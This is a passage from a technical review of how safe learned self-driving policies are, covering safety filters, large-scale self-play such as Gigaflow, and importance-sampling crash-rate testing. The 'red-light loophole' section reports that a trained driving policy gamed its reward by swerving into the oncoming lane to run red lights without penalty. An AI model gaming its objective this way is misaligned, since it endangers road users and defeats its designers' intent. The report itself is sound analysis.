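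Assumptions about other drivers matter just as much. Xu and colleagues assume that every vehicle runs the filter and shares its position and route without delay, and they exclude pedestrians. Their policies were as likely as not to enter the roundabout ahead of a vehicle 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers needed a gap of 3.89 seconds. The filter allows such entries because the approaching vehicle, running the same filter, will brake if necessary, whereas a human driver might not.

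The theorem also covers vehicle positions only at steps 0.1 seconds apart. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between steps, more than the 10 centimetres of clearance required between vehicles. The model leaves out tyre slip too, so a real car on ice could fail to stop as predicted.

The proof assumes that the vehicles start in a state where they can still avoid a collision. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the car may already be in a state with no safe action. Bouton and colleagues' method then chooses the least dangerous action, which is sensible but no longer meets the specification. When the network plans a path into the oncoming lane and no permitted command remains, the rules that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested stop the car, since they cannot find a better path.

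More pessimistic assumptions make such states rarer but also make the car drive more slowly. With the five rules in place, the share of unfamiliar routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more drives ran out of time. The share of routes completed cleanly still rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, because the rules prevented more failures than they caused.

### Policies that depend on their filter

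A filter can also weaken the policy behind it. If the filter prevents every crash during training, the policy never experiences the consequences of a dangerous action and may keep proposing it. Bouton and colleagues treat this as an advantage because training can focus on reaching the goal. But the policy has then not learned to avoid hazards that are missing from the filter's model.

Xu and colleagues counter this by deducting reward in proportion to how much the filter changes each action. Training with this deduction cut the share of actions the filter had to change from 13.7% to 6.1%. The policy itself also became much safer. With the filter switched off, collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km.

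Without the filter, the car would still collide about once every 25 km. A filter that prevented every collision while working would have to work for all but about one kilometre in 33,000 to keep the car within a limit of one collision per 829,000 km.

### Checking the assumptions one by one

Defenders of these methods can accept all these limits and still argue that the assumptions of a rule-based system are explicit, so engineers can test each one, whereas those inside a neural network are hard to identify. After a crash, investigators can check whether the sensors missed something, the brakes were too weak or another driver broke the rules.

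Researchers can check the mathematics separately from the car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies that the RSS distances for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other are safe if the assumptions hold. Road data can then be used to measure how often the assumptions fail. Xu and colleagues' results hold for any policy, so developers can retrain the network without proving the filter safe again, whereas they would have to restart a test based on kilometres driven.

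Sensing is the hardest part of this argument. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data can validate the sensors. They rely on at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without such an error would show that one system meets its required rate.

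The saving disappears if the systems tend to fail together, for example in heavy fog. If one in a thousand of the first system's errors coincided with an error in the second, joint failures would occur about once in 32 million hours, over 30 times the target rate. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would again take billions of hours of data, unless engineers could rule out the shared causes another way.

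## How safe are policies trained by large-scale self-play?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the Gigaflow policy with an ordinary crash penalty and an enormous amount of practice, without a collision constraint or safety filter. In simulation, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, which at face value comfortably meets a budget of one crash per 829,000 km. None of the constrained or filtered policies above drove far enough to support such a figure. The value of Gigaflow's result as safety evidence depends on how the researchers trained the policy and, even more, on the traffic they tested it in.

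### How Gigaflow trains a policy

In self-play, copies of the policy control the other road users, so the traffic becomes more skilful as training goes on. Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once and repeats these steps:

1. Place up to 150 road users at random on a synthetic town map. The simulator stretches, skews and mirrors eight maps to make 128.
2. Give each road user a destination, a size and its own set of reward weights. One may lose more than 3 points for a collision and another almost nothing.
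3. Let a single network choose every road user's actions. It receives the weights and destination of the road user it is controlling, but not those of the others.
4. Discard the least informative decisions and update the network on the rest.

A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine.

The random weights fill the roads with cautious, impatient and reckless drivers. The policy has to learn to handle all of them because other drivers' weights are hidden from it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of road users temporarily blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, which kept dangerous situations common during training. If the training traffic had been as safe as the traffic in the final test, the 1.6 billion km would have contained only about 530 incidents to learn from.

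The fourth step is advantage filtering. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. On an empty straight road the prediction is nearly exact, so the advantage is close to zero and training on that decision would barely change the policy. Gigaflow drops every decision whose advantage, positive or negative, is less than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the data and raises the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second.

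Advantage filtering also seems to improve driving. In trials with about 30% of the full computing budget, a policy trained without it levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time. Liu and Feng's method needs someone to define which samples are safety-critical, whereas advantage filtering selects the samples that the value function predicted poorly. It could still discard a near miss if the value function did not rate it as dangerous.

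The crash penalty is small. A collision costs at most 3 points plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, or 5 points at 20 m/s, while reaching a waypoint or destination earns 1 point. If we ignore the much smaller terms for comfort and lane position, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car reaches more than about five goals per crash. By Knox and colleagues' break-even calculation, this reward is as lenient as many of those they criticised. The trained policy crashes far less often than once per five goals, presumably because careful driving slows its progress very little, but nothing in the reward sets a rate of one crash per 3 million km.

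### What the 3 million km measure

For the long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a calmer version of the training environment. Each world held 50 vehicles, all driven by the same trained policy with the collision weight set to its maximum of 3. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and restored ordinary traffic-light timings. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and its input showed every vehicle as 10 cm larger on each side. As in training, the simulation had no cameras or other sensors, and therefore no sensor errors.

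An incident was any collision or departure from the road, a broader category than police-reported crashes. In that respect, the result is better than the comparison with 829,000 km suggests.

The main reason to doubt the safety of self-play policies is that they train in traffic made up of copies of themselves. These copies share the same habits, so each tends to do what the others are prepared for. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested the effect on their own self-play policy. It collided in 1.0% of short scenarios among copies of itself and in 2.7% among replayed recordings of human traffic. Some recorded vehicles drove into the car because they cannot react, but the policy was at fault in 2.1% of scenarios. Policies trained against recorded traffic showed the opposite pattern. They were at fault in only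 0.2–0.3% of scenarios with recorded traffic and did worse, at 0.8–1.2%, among copies of themselves.

Setting every driver to prioritise safety helps too. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) logged collisions in training traffic with similarly randomised weights. Vehicles with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of the collisions, although only about 19% of all pairs of vehicles would include one. On those figures, removing the most reckless tenth of drivers would cut the collision rate per pair by a little over a third. That is far too little to explain 3 million km by itself, but real traffic includes reckless drivers.

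Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that at such low crash rates, very rare software bugs dominated the remaining incidents. These included gaps in the simulated road surface that were sometimes less than a millimetre wide. The researchers repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, fixed the faults and retrained the policy. The final figure is therefore a better measure of the policy, but it applies to a simulated world from which they had removed many of the faults that caused incidents.

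### Collisions in other simulators

The same policy drove in simulators built by others, without further training. In nuPlan, which reconstructs recorded traffic from four cities, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. In Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it had 187 in 44,097. The surrounding vehicles mostly followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and assigned it a cause.

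| Cause, in the researchers' judgement | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario started in a collision, or sensor noise placed an object inside the car | 9 | 78 |
| Behaviour of another road user | 6 | 104 |
| Policy at fault | 0 | 5 |

The first row has good independent support. When Waymax replays the recorded human drives, it registers collisions in 0.61% of scenarios, more than the policy's 0.43%. Almost none of those human drivers can have actually crashed, so the benchmark evidently produces false collisions in about 0.6% of scenarios.

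The second row is more debatable, because the policy's own developers decided which collisions were avoidable. In nuPlan, four of the six collisions involved pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving away, and two involved vehicles that ran red lights. Excusing the policy seems fair in most of these cases. Yet nuPlan's automatic scoring gave it 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which suggests that the official rules counted most of the 15 against it. On CARLA, the researchers argue that avoiding pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road would take "drastic overfitting" to such scenarios. Human drivers slow down near people who might step out, so the policy may have been able to avoid some of those collisions by acting earlier. The researchers published videos of all the reported infractions, so others can check their judgements.

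Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put each scenario at under 100 metres, so all 44,097 cover at most about 4,400 km. Even by the developers' own count, the policy had five at-fault collisions in that distance, or one per 880 km. That is about 3,400 times the long test's rate of one incident per 3 million km. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy, since the scenarios probably contain more merges and difficult turns per kilometre than ordinary driving, and perception errors or erratic IDM vehicles contributed to the five collisions. But 4,400 km is also too short to support a much better figure, because even with no at-fault collisions, the rule of three would only have ruled out rates above about one per 1,500 km.

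### A replication aimed at a real city

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried to build a similar system that they could eventually run on a real car. Instead of Gigaflow's software, they used PufferDrive, a fast open-source simulator and training program, with a detailed map of Tartu containing 436 km of lanes. They had far less computing power and trained each model on a single graphics processor for eight to ten days. Their two networks each had about 600,000 parameters, roughly a tenth of Gigaflow's total. One, a Deep Sets model like Gigaflow's, was trained on 630 years of simulated driving, while the other, a Transformer, was slower to train and completed 57 years.

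| Policy | Simulated driving experience | Waymax scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | 0.43% |
| Tartu, Transformer | 57 years | 2.20% |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 630 years | 4.32% |

False collisions explain less of the result here. The researchers reviewed 56 failures, including departures from the road, and attributed only 20% to a vehicle appearing in front of or inside the car. In most of the others, the policy drove badly, for example by hitting the road edge, passing too close to another vehicle or running into one that had braked.

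In CARLA, by contrast, the Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did, but its driving score on one standard set of routes was 29 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. It lost most of those points by ignoring red lights and stop signs or failing to complete the route. A policy can therefore do reasonably well on a collision measure and still break traffic laws often.

Sisask and colleagues tested who gives way in 63 encounters where a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had legal priority. Hiding the give-way line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the policy had apparently learned its own way of deciding who goes first. That works when the same network drives both cars, but a human driver on the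 main road would expect the other car to wait.

The car also responded inconsistently to pedestrians. When one was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When one was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove past behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. The reward included no term for interacting with pedestrians, so any yielding had to come from other incentives.

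### The red-light loophole

The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A vehicle loses points if it touches the line while the line is red, but the line does not extend across the oncoming lane. In a clear case of reward hacking, the policy learned to steer into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

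The published reward weights explain the detour. At the settings used for testing, crossing the red line incurs a penalty of 1 point. Driving against the traffic incurs at most 0.025 points per 0.1-second step, or 0.25 points a second. A detour of less than about four seconds is therefore penalized less than running the light directly, and it gets the car to its next waypoint sooner than waiting would.

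Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this trick. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation and the training simulator does not. The researchers could not explain why Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, since as far as they could tell, Gigaflow modelled its lights and penalties in much the same way.

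A limit on collisions would not stop a policy from running red lights. A car that runs a red light when the road is clear causes no collision. When there is traffic, the other cars in self-play are copies of the same policy and may well avoid it.

### More scale or more rules

Sisask and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to train for longer and use larger networks. Gigaflow's results partly support this, since many of its harder skills appeared only after 90 million to 1.6 billion km. The Tartu results are less encouraging. Larger networks made little difference in preliminary trials, and the Transformer had half the collision rate of the Deep Sets model with less than a tenth of the experience, so network design matters as well as the amount of training. More training also cannot teach a policy to respect a give-way line if nothing in the training rewards doing so, and it may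 make the policy better at exploiting loopholes.

The second remedy is to align the policy with traffic law explicitly. Some changes are easy, such as an extra penalty for running a red light at a junction, whichever lane the car uses. Others are harder, and the researchers have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a vehicle gave way properly.

Rules written into a reward can have gaps. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) penalise only the vehicle at fault in a collision, which they found important for stable training. They treat whichever vehicle is clearly behind the other as at fault, or both if neither is. This avoids punishing a driver who is hit from behind, but it would also excuse one who cuts in sharply and is then hit, so a policy might learn that it can cut in without a penalty. Their policy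 reached its goal without a collision in 96.3% of 512 recorded highway scenarios.

### Adding a little human driving

Where a rule is difficult to write down, examples can stand in for it. Cornelisse and colleagues combined self-play in PufferDrive with a small amount of recorded human driving. They first trained a network to imitate the recordings and froze it. They then trained the driving policy by self-play, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, while minimising

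training loss = self-play loss + β × E[ KL(human ‖ policy) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the policy and the imitation network assign the same probability to every action, and it grows when the policy assigns low probability to actions that are likely under the imitation network. E is the average over the situations the policy encounters, and β sets the weight of the human examples.

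They tested each version on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenarios. The last three columns are for recorded human traffic.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
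| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The combined policy was also at fault less often than an imitation method trained on 52 days of driving, which was at fault in 1.6% of scenarios. The overall success rate hardly changed, because the combined policy left the road about twice as often as self-play alone. The paper emphasizes collisions, which is reasonable for traffic safety, but leaving the road can also kill someone.

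The remaining collisions were milder with human data. Without human data, 23.3% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With human data the share was 2.0%, or only about one collision. Speed probably explains much of the difference. The pure self-play policy reached its goal in 38 steps on average, while the version with human data took 64, kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions.

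Both versions still crash far more often than a limit for real roads would allow. If each scenario covers 100 metres, an at-fault collision rate of 0.6% means about one such collision every 17 km. On the 200 most difficult scenarios, the rate for the versions with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some recorded vehicles cut in so abruptly that the car had almost no chance to avoid them.

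### Does the traffic have to be copies of the policy?

Self-play produces only the situations that its simulated drivers create. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out that Gigaflow's training had no construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles or jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator adds all of these as scripted road users alongside the self-play traffic, and uses real maps from Waymo and nuPlan as well as synthetic ones. It runs 1.3 million steps a second on one server-grade graphics processor, compared with 745,000 for PufferDrive.

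The policy learned without human demonstrations. Wu and colleagues report that it is the first fully learned policy to lead both val14 and InterPlan. Val14 is the set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios on which Gigaflow had its 15 collisions, and InterPlan is a set of rarer and more interactive situations. This is encouraging evidence that policies can cope with hazards beyond ordinary traffic. However, the val14 score combines safety with progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, so it can't be converted into a crash rate.

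A policy can also reach the top of val14 with almost no self-play. In *DriveZero*, a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning among recorded and rule-based vehicles, some of which braked suddenly. It scored 94.25 out of 100 when the surrounding vehicles reacted to it, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.80. Letting the policy also control some of the other vehicles helped only slightly.

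He and colleagues blame the benchmark for this. Its reactive vehicles follow the IDM formula, so a policy gains little from practising with more natural drivers. That explanation fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that policies do best in the kind of traffic they trained in, but checking it properly would require test traffic that responds as people do. Another weakness of the benchmark as a guide to safety is that replaying the original human drives scores only 80.32 in the reactive version, because the other vehicles no longer behave as they did when the humans drove. He and colleagues used self-play to train the policy they have deployed on a small fleet of real cars, reasoning that rule-based and replayed traffic does not respond to a car as real drivers do.

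## How can a simulator measure a crash rate too low to wait for?

Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km per incident came from the simplest method, simulating ordinary traffic for a long time and counting incidents. A fast simulator makes this practical. A simulator that runs a car's complete driving software is usually far too slow, so researchers make dangerous situations more common and then correct the result to account for the change.

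### Counting crashes in ordinary traffic

Suppose that each simulated drive ends in a crash with probability p. After N drives, the share that crashed is an estimate of p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so estimating p to within 10% requires

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N) = 0.1p

For small p, this gives N ≈ 384/p, so the estimate needs about 384 crashes, however rare they are. If p is one in a million, that takes about 384 million drives.

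At 400 metres per drive, 384 million drives cover 154 million km. Gigaflow could simulate that distance in about 21 hours for less than $800. Testing the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe takes much longer. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several cloud servers to simulate the system driving 3,500 laps of a test circuit, which took about 936 hours. At that pace, 384 million laps would take about 11,700 years.

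Stopping the simulation early is risky because the estimated crash rate will most likely be too low. If the crash probability p is one in a million per drive, 100,000 drives have a 90% chance of containing no crash, which makes the estimate zero. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

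### Making crashes common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling replaces ordinary traffic with more dangerous traffic and gives each crash a weight. Let x stand for everything random in one drive, such as the other drivers' actions, and let f(x) be its probability in ordinary traffic. I(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash probability is the sum of I(x)f(x) over all possible drives. If the simulator draws drives with different probabilities g(x), we can multiply and divide by g(x) without changing the sum:

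p = Σ I(x) f(x) = Σ g(x) × I(x) × [ f(x) / g(x) ]

The right-hand side is an average over drives in the dangerous traffic, where each crash counts as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1. For example, a crash that the simulator made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose another driver runs the red light at a junction on one drive in 10,000, and the tested car crashes on one in 100 of those drives. If nothing else causes crashes, p is one in a million. If the simulator instead makes someone run the light on half of all drives, one drive in 200 ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The average weighted crash count per drive is 0.005 × 0.0002, which is again one in a million.

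The number of drives needed depends on how much the weighted results vary. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) gives the variance per drive as the average of I(x) times the squared weight, minus p². In the example, the variance falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the test needs about 5,000 times fewer drives.

A poor choice of g can be worse than plain simulation. Suppose the testers concentrate on sudden braking and, as a side effect, red-light running drops to one drive in a million. Each crash then has a weight of 100.

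| How often someone runs the light | Crashes per million drives | Weight of each crash | Drives needed for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (ordinary traffic) | 1 | 1 | 384 million |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 76,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 100 | 38 billion |

With the last choice, a test of a million drives has a 99% chance of containing no crash, which gives an estimate of zero. If it contains one crash, the estimate is 100 times too high. If nobody can run the light in the simulator, the error will stay hidden however many drives are run. Importance sampling is unbiased only if every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic can also happen in the simulated traffic.

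The best possible g would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every drive would then have a weight of exactly p, so one drive would be enough to measure p. Nobody can build this traffic without already knowing p, but a good method should approach it.

Long drives add another difficulty because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of all its random events. Suppose a nearby driver chooses between two actions with equal probability, ten times a second, and the simulator shifts the odds to 60:40. Over a 25-second drive of 250 choices, the average squared weight grows from 1 to about 27,000, so small changes to many choices can make an estimate unreliable.

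### An early test on a simulated highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole driving policies, including a neural network that drove from rendered camera images. They simulated the tested car and five others on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California.

To model traffic, they trained a group of neural networks to imitate drivers in public recordings of that road. They then fitted a probability distribution to the networks' final layers so that each simulated drive could sample a different driving style, as well as new starting positions and speeds.

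They measured risk by the shortest time-to-collision during a drive and estimated the probability that it would fall below a threshold, which is not quite the probability of a crash. They calculated the time from the centre of the car, so sideswipes produced lower values than front or rear collisions, and many of the events below the lowest thresholds were sideswipes.

To find a good sampling distribution, they used the *cross-entropy method*:

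1. Simulate a batch of drives, starting with ordinary traffic.
2. Pick out the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%.
3. Shift the sampling distribution towards those drives, taking account of how likely each is in ordinary traffic.
4. Repeat with the new distribution.

The search learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For one event with a probability of very roughly 1 in 100,000, the standard error from 100,000 drives fell from 14 to 9 per million.

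That gain is modest, and it doesn't count the drives used in the search. For the policy that drove without cameras, O'Kelly and colleagues report a variance 2 to 16 times lower, so their 100,000 final drives gave an estimate as precise as 200,000 to 1.6 million plain ones would have. But the search had already used 500,000 drives. Simulations of the camera-based policy ran about 15 times slower, so their computing budget limited that search to 20,000 drives.

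The gain was small in part because the search had to control about 500 random quantities at once. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the search close to ordinary traffic, partly to keep the weights numerically stable.

### Changing one driver at the right moment

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that a few well-chosen changes to ordinary traffic are enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the calculation in detail. At each time step, the simulator scores every nearby vehicle's possible manoeuvres:

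criticality = probability of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic × estimated chance that it causes a crash

The simulator adds up the scores for each vehicle. If every total is zero, all the vehicles drive normally. Otherwise, the vehicle with the highest total becomes more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and the others drive normally.

Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in, and the simulator raises it to 1 in 10. The weight of the drive is multiplied by 0.001 if the driver cuts in, and by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, if not. Across many simulated drives, this multiplier averages exactly 1, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Vehicles whose behavior the simulator doesn't alter multiply the weight by 1, so most of a long drive adds no noise.

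The tested car's decisions do not appear in the weight, because its policy is the same in both kinds of traffic. Testers can therefore use the method on a car without knowing how its software works.

In their 2023 *Nature* paper on dense reinforcement learning, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network only on safety-critical moments and let it decide when dangerous manoeuvres would happen. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), this makes test vehicles meet rare events more often and makes testing much cheaper.

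The tests used a real car running Autoware on a highway track and on the urban streets of Mcity. The other vehicles were virtual, and an augmented-reality system sent simulated data about them to the car's software. The method reached its estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. That speed-up would reduce the 384 million drives in the example to between 3,840 and 384,000.

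*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats everything random in the environment, including sensor noise, as one adversary, rather than only a vehicle or pedestrian. It uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the chance of failure from each state, then more often samples events that lead to riskier states. In a toy task, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had to cross a grid without entering lava. The method measured the policy's failure rate of about 4 in 1,000 after 552 episodes, while plain simulation took 19,306. The method also keeps every event's probability above a minimum, so no single step can receive an enormous weight.

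### Fitting the test to the car

The simulator has to calculate criticality before the tested car faces a manoeuvre, so it uses a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for the car, to estimate whether the manoeuvre would cause a crash. If the surrogate could brake in time but the tested car could not, the simulator treats the manoeuvre as harmless and rarely produces it.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, showed this failure in simulated overtaking. The tested car followed a vehicle that could pull out to pass a slower one, and might then run into it from behind. When they built the test around a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimate never reached the true crash rate.

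Combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate corrected this. With equal shares of each, the estimates agreed with plain simulation for all three cars tested. The adaptive version uses early tests to find which manoeuvres make the car being tested crash, then adjusts the shares so that the combined surrogate predicts those crashes as closely as possible. The table shows the average number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

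| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | Equal shares | Adapted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| The same model, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

Adaptation took only 35,000 to 49,000 extra tests. The overall speed-up was 43 to 46 times, far below the thousands in the *Nature* paper, though the two experiments used different traffic and cars. Tightening the margin from 30% to 10% multiplies every number in the table by nine, so the learned policy would still need about 33 million tests.

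The first row is an easy case because one of the three surrogates was identical to the tested car, and the method correctly gave that surrogate 95% of the weight. If a car had weaknesses that none of the surrogates shared, the test would miss them and the result would look reassuring. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse set of surrogates, but testers cannot be sure a set is diverse enough for a car they have not yet tested.

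### Finding failures gives no crash rate

Many simulation tools look for crashes without estimating how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing, a well-known example, was first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

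*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure

Here s₀ to sₜ are the successive states of the simulation, a₀ to aₜ are the disturbances the search chooses, and P is the probability of the whole sequence. Reinforcement learning can solve this problem by training a program to cause crashes through the most plausible disturbances it can find.

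The search gives the probability of the most likely crash path, while a crash rate depends on the sum over all crash paths. Suppose a car can crash in a million slightly different ways, each with a probability of 10⁻¹². Its total crash probability is one in a million, but the search would report only 10⁻¹². If another car had only one way to crash, with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the search would rank it as more dangerous, even though its total crash probability is a thousand times lower.

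The failures can also be uninformative. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the search tends to find crashes that no car could avoid, and the same kinds repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search uncovered a wider range of failures. In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) dealt with repetition after generating the crashes. They trained background vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible, then grouped similar crashes so that engineers could study a typical case from each group.

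Searches like these are useful for debugging, and a version of adaptive stress testing can look for failures that occur in one system but not in another. That would help a developer check whether an update has introduced new faults, but it would not show that the updated car crashes less often than once per 829,000 km.

### Measuring a complete driving system in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe in both ways. One test used 14 kinds of situation at low, medium and high levels of risk. To pass a kind of situation, the software had to avoid a collision in every case, and it passed six of the 14. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the software collided in 79% of cases. That percentage is a poor guide to the collision rate in ordinary driving, because the testers deliberately sampled difficult cases more heavily.

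The other test used importance sampling to measure a crash rate. Autoware.Universe drove laps of a simulated Mcity, which has roundabouts, a main road and intersections with traffic lights. It crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or about once every 535 km. The comparable rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about 1,000 times lower. The simulation supplied the exact positions of other road users, so the crashes came from poor decisions, not faulty perception.

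The laps also exposed faults in Autoware.Universe. In one roundabout, it sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck, a fault its developers have since fixed. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection to give way to a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

A car this unsafe is an easy test of the method, because plain simulation could have measured its crash rate to within 10% in about 128,000 miles. The same measurement would take 128 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. A harder test would be to measure such a car with both methods and check that they agree.

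### Every error in the traffic carries over

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the dangerous traffic and the assumed ordinary traffic, but not for differences between the assumed traffic and real traffic. If drivers at the example junction run the red light once in 5,000 drives instead of the assumed once in 10,000, the estimated crash probability is half the true one. Running more simulations narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this error.

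Such errors can multiply. If a crash takes three mistakes in a row and the model makes each half as likely as it really is, the simulated crash will be an eighth as likely as the real one.

Extreme behaviour is the hardest part of traffic to model, and it matters most for crashes. Many models assume that drivers' random deviations follow a bell curve, which puts the chance of a deviation beyond six standard deviations at about two in a billion. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares this assumption with a shifted power law, under which the probability falls much more slowly as deviations grow. In large simulations, the bell curve significantly underestimated real crash rates, while the power law gave a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, which did not differ significantly from the real one. An importance-sampling test built on the bell curve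 would have given a very precise estimate, but it would still have been too low.

Liu and colleagues adjust their simulated traffic until its crash rate is realistic. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. In each round, the researchers run the simulation, compare its mix of crash types with real records, and raise or lower the probability of each type of error by at most a factor of two. The final traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with a real rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. This match helps confirm that the adjustment worked, but it is weaker independent evidence that the traffic is realistic, because the researchers tuned the model to match crash statistics.

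Human crash statistics also contain little information about situations that people handle easily. If a cyclist wobbles towards a car, nearly every human driver gives a little more room and there is no crash to record. The simulated traffic could therefore contain a tenth as many wobbling cyclists as real traffic and still match the crash records. If a learned policy handles them badly, its estimated rate of such crashes would then be a tenth of the true rate.

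Recordings of ordinary traffic can supply some of the missing frequencies, but they don't show how people will behave around a driverless car. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their highway data contain no such interactions, and that a crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that the traffic model can be estimated from data. They add that their search can still find dangerous scenarios when the model is somewhat wrong. Estimating a crash rate requires accurate frequencies, but a simulated crash can reveal a real fault even when its simulated frequency is wrong.

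## What is lost when a simulator-trained policy drives a real car?

A simulator can get more than traffic wrong. A real car responds differently to its controls, its sensors make mistakes, and a road test may judge the driving by different rules. Researchers call the resulting change in a policy's behaviour the sim-to-real gap, but few have measured it on a vehicle. According to Delavari and colleagues, the vast majority of studies that apply deep reinforcement learning to driving stay in simulation. Even some teams that built campus maps or golf-cart prototypes had collected no real sensor data.

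### Where simulation and reality differ

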